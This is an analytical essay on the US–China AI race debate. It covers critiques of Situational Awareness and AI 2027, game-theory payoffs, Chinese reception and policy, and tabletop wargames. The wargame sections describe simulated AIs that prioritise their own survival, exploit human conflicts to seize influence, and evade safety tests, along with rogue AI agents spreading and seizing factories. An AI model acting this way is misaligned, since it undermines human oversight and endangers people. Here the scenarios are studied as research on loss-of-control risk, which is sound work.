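War is less certain than this reasoning suggests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be much more likely once an intelligence explosion was visibly under way. The danger of war therefore grows as leaders come to believe *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*.

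The same assumptions raise the risk from loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat any army would be as dangerous to its developers as to their enemies if it escaped control, though they do not estimate how likely that is. A decisive advantage also implies very fast progress, since otherwise rivals would keep up. Fast progress leaves little time to test whether methods that control one system still work on a much stronger successor, and competition encourages developers to move people and computing power away from that work.

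Even a superintelligence that obeyed its developers could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup far easier. A rushed and secret project would also give the public little chance to decide who should hold such power. Aschenbrenner trusts the American system of government to manage this risk. Katzke and Futerman reply that checks and balances work because no branch can overpower the others, and that superintelligence might allow one to do so.

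Their argument depends on its premises, so it is least relevant to people who reject them. Someone who agrees with Fearon that deterrence would survive has less to fear from an American superintelligence project and also less to gain from one.

### Two games

Supporters of racing often think the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so, and races only because it fears being left behind.

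*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and revises its payoffs in two steps. It first lowers the payoff when both countries race, because of the risk of catastrophe. It then lowers the payoff for racing alone, because even the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The table gives one country's payoffs at each stage, with Katzke and Futerman's for comparison. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values.

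| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view of racing | After counting the risks | After doubting a decisive lead | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that inspectors would not have to catch every violation. The threshold is so low partly because being left behind scores only one point lower than a race between both countries. If being left behind scored −10, which is closer to how Aschenbrenner sees a Chinese victory, a country would need to be about 58% confident that its rival would hold back. Inspections therefore have to be more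 reliable when a government thinks losing would be worse.

Their own worked example is even more demanding. In it, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. They accept that a government concerned only with survival would go ahead. On these figures, an agreement would persuade such a government to stop only if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. The example leaves out war and the concentration of power, which would make going ahead less attractive, but an agreement would matter most at a moment like this.

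Even after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's two revisions, the payoffs alone give a country no reason to hold back. If its rival holds back, it does equally well by racing or holding back, and if its rival races, it does better by racing too. The case for restraint therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation would bring benefits of its own and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

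### Why a race makes safety work less useful

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the objection that slowing down would not help safety research. Many supporters of racing think alignment researchers need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing the AI industry would also slow safety research.

Their answer uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which development stays safe as long as AI is no more capable than developers know how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is getting close to that limit. These tests are useful only if developers can stop when the results are bad. In a race, a company might learn that its next model is dangerous and release it anyway.

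They add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Researchers would reach any given level of capability sooner and with less safety work done. The AIs helping them would be just as capable but would have less time to help.

Alignment also addresses only some of the dangers. An obedient AI could help a small group seize power, and fear of a rival's obedient AI could start a war. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, negotiations and public argument, which better software can't speed up very much. A supporter of racing could reply that a sufficiently capable AI might help with negotiations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that it could play some role, but doubt that technical progress would be enough.

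### What if China does not stop?

These arguments don't settle what an American president should do if China refuses to slow down. Without an agreement that both sides can check, American restraint may give China the lead. Vice President Vance raised this worry, and the critics of racing take it seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They also write that racing would seem to be one of the few ways left for a country to protect itself if AGI would bring a decisive advantage and governments could not agree to cooperate.

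They argue that such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they saw little sign of an all-out race, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They think an American decision to race could change this, because China might conclude that it had to race too and stop believing that mutual restraint was possible.

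Deterrence is one course between racing and trusting China. Each country threatens to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might allow time for safety work and diplomacy. But better algorithms would eventually let developers use smaller data centres that are easier to hide. If companies also learned to block cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and a mistaken belief about what was inside a building could start a war.

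Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about an agreement because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres, which satellites can see. They apply Vaynman and Volpe's framework for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and conclude that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed. They would limit only the most advanced general systems. But they admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. The same technical progress therefore threatens both deterrence and an agreement, which is a reason to begin negotiating early.

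Rendall and colleagues ask whether racing would work, emphasising that the United States could lose. They also find three gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then set safety rules. The plan would work only if China refrained from attacking before the Americans won, if China then accepted American terms or was weak enough to disarm without intolerable harm, and if Washington cared about safety once it was ahead. They doubt the last condition because the Trump administration has sought AI dominance while showing little interest in alignment. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

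These are good reasons to think racing is a worse choice than its supporters believe, but they do not show that unilateral restraint is better. That depends on how likely each disaster is and how bad a Chinese victory would be, and people who agree about almost everything else can disagree about this.

### A worked illustration

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on these judgements. In this example, a future in which the United States wins and controls its AI is worth 1, and a future in which nobody controls AI is worth 0. If racing guarantees that the United States finishes first, but the country loses control of its AI with probability r, then racing is worth 1 − r.

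If America slows down, its risk of losing control of its AI falls to s, but China wins with probability q. China's AI escapes control with probability c, and a Chinese victory in which China keeps control is worth L. Slowing down is then worth (1 − q)(1 − s) + q(1 − c)L. The first term is the value of the cases in which America wins anyway, and the second is the value of those in which China wins.

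| | Reader who fears losing control | Reader who fears losing to China |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing control if America races (r) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Risk of losing control if America slows (s) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance that China wins if America slows (q) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Risk that China's AI escapes control (c) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of a controlled Chinese victory (L) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Value of racing** | **0.50** | **0.90** |
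| **Value of slowing down** | **0.66** | **0.49** |

Two readers of *AI 2027* can equally dislike the idea of a Chinese victory and still reach opposite conclusions about racing. The one who fears losing control finds the race ending believable and doubts that a slower America would lose. The other doubts that ordinary training would produce anything like Agent-4 and takes the Chinese threat more seriously. They can disagree without either misreading the story, because they doubt different parts of it.

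Each reader might change their mind if the numbers were different. The reader who fears China would prefer to slow down if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 60% to about 6%. Without an agreement, they would still prefer to slow down if they thought racing had a 46% chance of causing a ruinous war and slowing down had none. The reader who fears losing control would switch to racing if they thought a Chinese victory would be worse than extinction by almost as much as an American victory would be better. On this last view, Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

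The risk that China's AI escapes control makes little difference to either reader in the table, because both already place a low value on a Chinese victory. But if the reader on the right did not care which country won, L would be 1 and the risk would matter more. With c at 0.1, slowing down would score 0.92 and narrowly beat racing. With c at 0.5, it would score only 0.68. Someone with no fear of Chinese rule could therefore decide to race because they thought Chinese developers would be careless. *AI 2027* lends some support to this reasoning, since China's AI is misaligned in both endings.

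The value of r is too uncertain to settle the argument. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Both values in the table are compatible with that conclusion.

The same division appears among experts. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts into three groups. One expects the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the others, and another expects humanity to lose control of it. These two groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its developers can control it. The third group expects AI to replace many workers without overturning the balance of power. Someone in this group who became convinced that superintelligence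 is near could favor either racing or stopping.

The calculation treats q as fixed, which assumes that China's chance of winning does not depend on what Americans do or say. Critics who worry about the effect of the two texts reject that assumption.

### Treating AI as a matter of national survival

One critic of *Situational Awareness* objects that Aschenbrenner securitises AI, meaning that he presents it as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. In securitisation theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority describes it as one and the relevant audience agrees, regardless of how many people it kills. For example, a missile that killed five people in a neighbouring country might well start a war, but nobody would expect that country to bomb a coal plant near the border that killed ten of its people a year.

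Responses also depend on whose survival is thought to be at stake. The natural responses to a threat to the nation are secrecy, military strength and a determination to stay ahead, whereas a threat to humanity gives governments a reason to restrain themselves together.

The critic takes this distinction from Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to possible threats to everyone, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and damage to the ozone layer. Sears found that the powers' responses tended to fail when they put national survival ahead of humanity. After 1945, for example, some scientists and officials wanted international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union were more afraid of each other's bombs than of the danger to humanity, and built their own.

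According to the critic, Aschenbrenner makes the same mistake. *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, and it presents China as the threatening outsider more often than it does AI. These counts are weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner devotes a whole chapter to controlling superintelligence. But they do reflect his emphasis, because two of his three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead.

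Aschenbrenner expects that once the United States is ahead, officials will use part of its lead for safety. The critic's more important objection is that a government which had spent years treating AI supremacy as a condition of survival would be unlikely to give some of it up. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. To slow down for safety, the officials in charge of an American superintelligence project would have to abandon the reasoning that had justified it, just when success seemed closest.

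The trust dilemma is also a problem for Sears's argument. Katzke and Futerman quote him as reasoning that a threat to humanity must also threaten every nation, so governments that care about national survival ought to deal with it. They reply that a government may fear its rival more, and may think that removing the danger to humanity would leave it exposed to that rival. Describing AI as a threat to everyone would not remove that fear unless the government also had reason to believe that its rival would hold back.

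The historical cases also don't show that concern for national security always prevents cooperation. The critic counts nuclear non-proliferation as at least a partial success for the idea of protecting humanity, but the superpowers also had a selfish reason to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Similarly, governments that still thought about AI mainly in national terms might agree to limit it if they thought an uncontrolled AI would threaten their own hold on power.

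### Alerting Beijing

An American political commentator who reviewed *Situational Awareness* worried that Americans might alert China to superintelligence. He was willing to assume that it would arrive by 2027 and have military value, but doubted that China would notice in time on its own. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged in a podcast interview that publishing carried this risk, and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him.

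The commentator thought this missed the real danger, which was that the essay could persuade officials in Washington to treat AI mainly as a security matter. The Chinese government would then see what they were doing and copy them, even if its own leaders never read the essay. He believed governments often copy each other instead of working out what would serve them best. As an example, he noted that China had not tried to genetically engineer smarter citizens, although some Americans had predicted it would. When a Chinese scientist produced the first gene-edited baby, there was an outcry abroad and China imprisoned him. The commentator suggested that China would have taken more interest if Western governments had spent years discussing the military uses of genetic engineering.

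He concluded that American laboratories should improve their security quietly. This would protect them from theft, as Aschenbrenner wants, without announcing a contest. But the trillion-dollar government project that Aschenbrenner predicts could not be built quietly, so it would be hard to combine with this approach.

The worry is plausible, but one case from biotechnology is weak evidence for it. Gene-edited children would take decades to affect a country's power, so China had no urgent reason to compete, whereas AI already has obvious military and commercial uses. The argument is also strongest if AGI is very close. If it is ten years away, China has plenty of time to notice on its own.

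### The race as a dangerous fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks, goes further and calls the race itself a dangerous fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he also thinks the story does harm even if it doesn't cause a race, because it creates mistrust and makes cooperation harder.

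His claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he accepts that AI may one day let the leading developer turn its lead into a lasting global advantage, but he disputes that China is already competing for that advantage. If he is right, Americans who race to stop China may be responding to a race China has not yet joined, and may help prompt it to join.

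*Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* would become a self-fulfilling prophecy only if American readers came to believe that China was racing, policy changed as a result, and Chinese leaders then noticed the change, connected it with superintelligence and sped up their own work. The two governments could stop at any of these points. Rendall and colleagues themselves describe one place where the sequence has faltered. The American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of racing.

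The way the texts are presented could make readers more likely to believe them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined futures that people do not recognise as fiction because they come with scientific or technical authority. He argues that such futures attract money and guide decisions, and so help to bring about the technology they describe. *AI 2027*, a story with quantitative forecasts, seems to fit his description. However, he doubts that AGI is feasible at all, and his paper is theoretical and does not measure how any text changed its readers' behaviour.

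### A rivalry older than the texts

The obvious reply to all these critics is that the rivalry came first. In 2018, six years before Aschenbrenner published his essay, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that people were increasingly describing AI development as a race. They said this language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They warned about the dangers of this language separately from those of an actual race, and listed cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict among the possible consequences.

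The rivalry would have existed even if Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had published nothing. Officials who already feared China would have gone on fearing it, and Chinese companies can see for themselves what American models do and how much their developers spend. The idea of a decisive strategic advantage had been in print since at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in a book on superintelligence.

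This reply is strong against the charge that the two texts caused competition between the United States and China, but weaker against the claim that they changed what the competition was about. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that most American politicians still wanted a general lead in technology, and that the idea of a race to superintelligence was only beginning to gain influence. In such a race, unlike in a contest for a general lead, both sides face a deadline and any delay looks dangerous. The texts could have spread the idea of such a race among people who already saw China as a rival.

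Silence about the dangers of a race would also have made restraint harder. In a trust dilemma, each government holds back because it knows that a race would be ruinous and expects the other to know this too. If nobody explained the danger in public, neither government could count on the other to understand it. Katzke and Futerman therefore want to create a shared understanding of the risks before a race begins, which requires somebody to describe what a race would involve.

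The effect of describing a race therefore depends largely on which part of the description readers believe. In the illustration above, a text that convinced people only that superintelligence would be decisive would make a Chinese victory look worse and racing more attractive. A text that also convinced them that a hurried developer would probably lose control would raise r and could make racing less attractive. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* make both claims. A reader who already fears China, and who has never seen an AI system escape its developers' control, may find the first claim much easier to accept than the second.

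## How Chinese readers took the scenarios, and whether China is racing

American forecasts can reach Chinese leaders through translations or through the policies they inspire in Washington. Early Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* gives some idea of what the public in China heard, but reveals almost nothing about what the leadership thought. There is much more evidence about whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence or soon will be, as both texts assume.

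### The first Chinese coverage of AI 2027

Researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs for discussion of *AI 2027*, mainly from 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after its release. They analysed nine items: an article that ran on several news platforms, a forum thread, two videos, and five blog or social media posts. The only full Chinese translation they found was by Google's Gemini, an AI model, and had 105 views.

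The most prominent item was an article by the technology outlet New Intelligence Era, which appeared on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, within a day or so of the release. Under the headline of a "doomsday timeline", it listed the automation of programming, the arrival of AGI in July 2027 and Agent-5's consolidation of power. The timeline left out everything about China, including the theft of Agent-2. Someone who read only this version could have come away worried about losing control of AI, but would have found no mention of a race with China.

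Three other items also left out the rivalry. A Tencent News writer, who called the scenario scare-mongering but worth reading, kept only one line about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that it had already woken up. A video account posted a 46-minute excerpt of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, and the excerpt ended before the discussion of racing China.

Some less prominent writers were more candid. One blogger presented the scenario as science fiction and described the stolen model, Taiwan and both endings, but the post had only 24 views about two weeks later. Another, Liu Wei, covered the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, referring to China as "East Big". He left out the slowdown ending, so his readers did not learn about the choice that might avert this danger.

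The thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had over 155,000 views. Many users objected to China's role as the antagonist. Some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster.

Users in the thread also cited Aschenbrenner, ten months after he published *Situational Awareness*, so his argument had reached at least a few Chinese readers. There is much less evidence of how they reacted to it than of how they reacted to *AI 2027*. His essay treats the Chinese Communist Party as the enemy more openly than *AI 2027* does, so the users who complained about *AI 2027* would probably have liked his essay less.

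### Why the omissions show little about Beijing

The missing passages don't show what Chinese officials think, because a cautious author, an editor, a publisher or a censor could have removed them. Several writers also gave the scenario's length as 76 pages when it has 71, which suggests that they copied from one another. Some of the omissions may therefore come from one person's decision.

The censors did not block the *AI 2027* website, although its story includes the fall of the Communist Party. Perhaps the leadership did not yet regard superintelligence as a security matter. Or the censors may have seen no need to act, because few people were reading the site and they focus on material that could mobilise large numbers. One commenter on the research guessed that the authorities knew China was behind and planned to catch up sooner than the forecasters expected. Nine items from one week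 cannot confirm or rule out any of these explanations.

The researchers proposed watching for stronger signs that Beijing had begun to take AGI seriously, such as blocks on foreign forecasts, tighter control of discussion at home, and official messages about AGI. Official and semi-official writing on superintelligence became easier to find in 2026, but the views in it differ.

### Later Chinese writing about superintelligence

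Some Chinese discussion of superintelligence resembles the reading of the scenarios as warnings. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the words "Better slow than sorry". At a Shanghai conference in July, a Fudan University team released *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), a report on the risks of superintelligence. In September, the state-run *Global Times* reported warnings by three Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the article in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

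Within days, however, Beijing rejected such talk as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times. The columnist thinks Chinese officials worry less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, has published both kinds of argument. In spring 2026 it ran articles that an American supporter of racing could use. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), by the head of a state research academy, cited Xi Jinping's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey, placed China in the "first tier" of AI powers and described it as being at a critical moment.

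In November an article in the same journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the Chinese term can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, the article does not call for a slowdown, and some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the article shows that the central idea of both American texts can now appear in a leading party journal.

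### What the Chinese state is doing

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to bring AI into every industry. As Transformer points out, its drafters didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. They were most concerned with economic growth and the country's demographic problems. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean report. Neither target requires AI that is smarter than its users. Officials said in December 2026 that over 30% of large industrial firms were using AI in manufacturing.

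The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is cautious wording for a goal said to decide which country rules the world. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a threshold. Economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which a country could adopt two years late without losing its independence, though it would be poorer for a while.

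A serious state project to build AGI would also need to gather computing power in one place, as the fictional Chinese government does in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. Transformer found no concerted move to do this, but its article appeared in the spring, before the scenario's date. Later reports still describe companies paying for their own expansion. ByteDance arranged a loan of almost $30 billion, and Alibaba sold new shares to fund AI infrastructure. This looks like commercial competition rather than a merged national effort, although outsiders might not see a secret one.

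State support for chips is more ambiguous. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a Bulgarian report, describes the industry ministry's December press conference on AI+, where the ministry promised to concentrate on key technologies including high-performance chips and basic algorithms. China would need such chips to race to AGI, but it would also need them to run ordinary AI in factories while American export controls remain in force.

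### What the laboratories want

The heads of Chinese AI companies are much more ambitious than the planners. Thompson (2026), who interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, devoted to building AGI. One of the specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, said that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that executives at other companies talk to shareholders about recursive self-improvement, the process behind the intelligence explosion in both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. He called himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously.

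Interest in recursive self-improvement matches the two forecasts more closely than a general wish to build AGI does. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has called it a critical path to AGI while warning about human oversight. The company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

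Chinese researchers also disagree about the route to AGI. Several prominent scientists think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, as saying that Chinese thinking favours learning through robots over a rapid explosion in software. Robots and factories take time to build, so if that route proves necessary, progress would probably be slower than in either text, and a lead of a few months would matter less.

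A company can also pursue AGI without its government doing so, as American companies did for years before most officials in Washington took notice. The evidence from the laboratories makes it likely that several Chinese firms are racing one another and their American competitors, but it does not establish that the Chinese state is racing too.

### How close China is

Chinese models have stayed months behind the best American ones over the past year, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a briefing on an investment site, puts the lead at about six and a half months and credits the estimate to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute's analysts reportedly calculated that a sixteenfold American advantage in computing power for training would give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies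 recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest a weakness in Aschenbrenner's security plan. Guards and sealed data centres protect a model's weights but do little to stop a rival from learning from a product sold to the public.

The United States has a clearer advantage in money and chips. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. But Chinese spending is growing fast. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was 176% higher than a year earlier.

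Qian does not share Aschenbrenner's view that plentiful electricity will help China catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace advanced chips and memory. Qian also does not think that researchers returning from America will close the gap. Of the Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still at one in 2025.

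Qian argues that many Americans believe China is about to catch up because they mistake its ambitions for achievements, often by reading central policy documents as descriptions of what China can already do. People in Washington told Qian that America needed to be further ahead before it could comfortably slow down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for safety work, because without a number nobody can tell when the lead is large enough to start.

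### How American race language sounds in China

Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. Officials who propose restrictions in Beijing presumably face the same objection as those in Washington, that the other country has announced it will not stop.

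This is one participant's remark, retold by someone who already doubted that rivalry was the right framing, and it doesn't show that Beijing dropped any particular safeguard. But some Zhihu users also responded to *AI 2027* by calling for more rivalry, even though the story shows rivalry ending in disaster. They urged their government to take a harder line with the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan".

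Xi has used the contrast to China's advantage. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said that AI development should not be a "solo performance by a single country", and he has offered developing countries help with open-source AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in November, at a summit Xi chaired in Shenzhen, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said he would oppose any "globalist" regulation of it. Xi's language doesn't prove that China is showing restraint, since a country that is behind has good reason to ask the leader to share.

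### What this does to the race reading

The argument that America should race because China is already racing to superintelligence is weak. China's published plans are about adopting AI, its AI companies raise much of their own money, and the Chinese laboratories that do want AGI have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

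Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to refute, because he expected a Chinese project to begin only once the Communist Party understood what AGI could do. A government that compares AI to electricity has not reached that point, so its present plans are poor evidence of what it would do afterwards. It might centralise its chips and race, but it might also seek a treaty, as its fictional leaders do in *AI 2027*, especially if it believed *Qiushi*'s warning about survival and knew it was behind.

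American decisions could affect which of these happens. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American solutions to alignment and security. If he is right, a faster American programme would give them more to copy, and if American companies neglected safety to stay ahead, Chinese laboratories would not have the solutions they were counting on.

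Thompson often hears people argue that America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The claim that China won't is a prediction about how it would respond to an offer Washington has not yet made. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, and neither Trump nor Bessent announced a limit on how fast either country may build AI.

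## Evidence from wargames, framing experiments and the AI 2040 scenario

The United States has not offered China a joint slowdown, so nobody has seen how China would respond, but players in tabletop exercises have tried such offers. The designers of an exercise can also change the setting, for example by making one government more afraid of AI, and see whether the players choose a different policy. Researchers could similarly give readers differently worded versions of one forecast and compare their reactions. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had written *AI 2027* as a forecast, published *AI 2040*, which openly recommends a deal with China.

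### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's exercises. About a dozen people took part, including one who played the US President, one who played his chief of staff and one who represented the whole AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team led the game. Each round took 30 minutes and stood for a few months, during which AI improved as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. The players pursued their characters' goals, drawing on what they knew about fields such as AI and national security.

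Adler, an AI researcher, began by rolling dice to determine his AI's values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity. Another roll might have given him one that shared human values. The exercise therefore allows for an American AI that turns out to be safe even though the United States races, a possibility *AI 2027* leaves out.

The wargame's designers decide how likely the AI is to have misaligned goals. Racing would usually end badly if five faces of a die meant misaligned goals, but the same decisions by the same players would usually end well if only one face did.

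One player has described two other versions of the game. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China had the more worried and competent government, and its leaders would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

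China failed because it had little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and could refuse a treaty, keep winning and accept some risk that AI would take over. When the United States proposed the pause in the other version, China was happy to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in that game, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. Kokotajlo thought China could have played "Optimal China" more boldly and sought a deal earlier, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time.

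These results bear on Vance's worry that China would carry on if America paused. They suggest that an American offer would be worth much more than a Chinese one, since the country that is ahead has something to give up. But they come from one run of each version and from one player's account, and the first version assumed an American government that its players found unlikely.

In "Optimal China", as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs used every conflict between humans to gain influence. The American companies' safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, so they missed an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. The player who reported the game doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the AIs in these exercises.

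### How rules can build a race in

If a wargame starts nine months before superintelligence, players don't have time for three years of negotiation, whatever they decide. A game with the same characters that began in 2024 would have given cautious governments more options.

The characters' instructions also affect the outcome. If the rules tell an American president to keep ahead of China, a player who obeys them has not shown that real presidents would race. The first of the two versions above is biased the other way, because its American government wanted a pause from the start. Players also have no election to lose and no shareholders to face, so they may find a pause easier than a real president or chief executive would.

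The rules can also make a decisive lead more plausible by concentrating computing power. In "Optimal China", the AIs in OpenAI's data centres grew from about 20% of the world's AI population to just over 50%. Someone who read about the game expected a future with thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. A person involved in the game replied that it did include many such AIs, but that the five largest groups controlled something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. If power had been spread more evenly, an AI that turned against its makers would have faced more rivals.

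In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, people play countries, chiefly the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The game is meant to simulate an AI race, so players' racing is weak evidence about whether governments would start a race of their own accord. Such a game is better suited to finding out what could go wrong once a race has begun, such as an agreement that nobody can enforce.

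### RAND's simulated crises

RAND's exercises are closer to how the American government makes decisions. According to RAND's page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders and others. In the usual format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours as senior officials of the National Security Council, responding to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players need no preparation. They discuss the crisis, receive worse or unexpected news, discuss it again and recommend a response to the President.

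*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", with different participants. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and seizing factories. The players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack.

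| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| **The Chinese government** | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| **Terrorists** | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| **A rogue AI** | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its close help with a rogue AI. The damage was the same in every case, so whether they treated China as an enemy or a partner depended on who was responsible.

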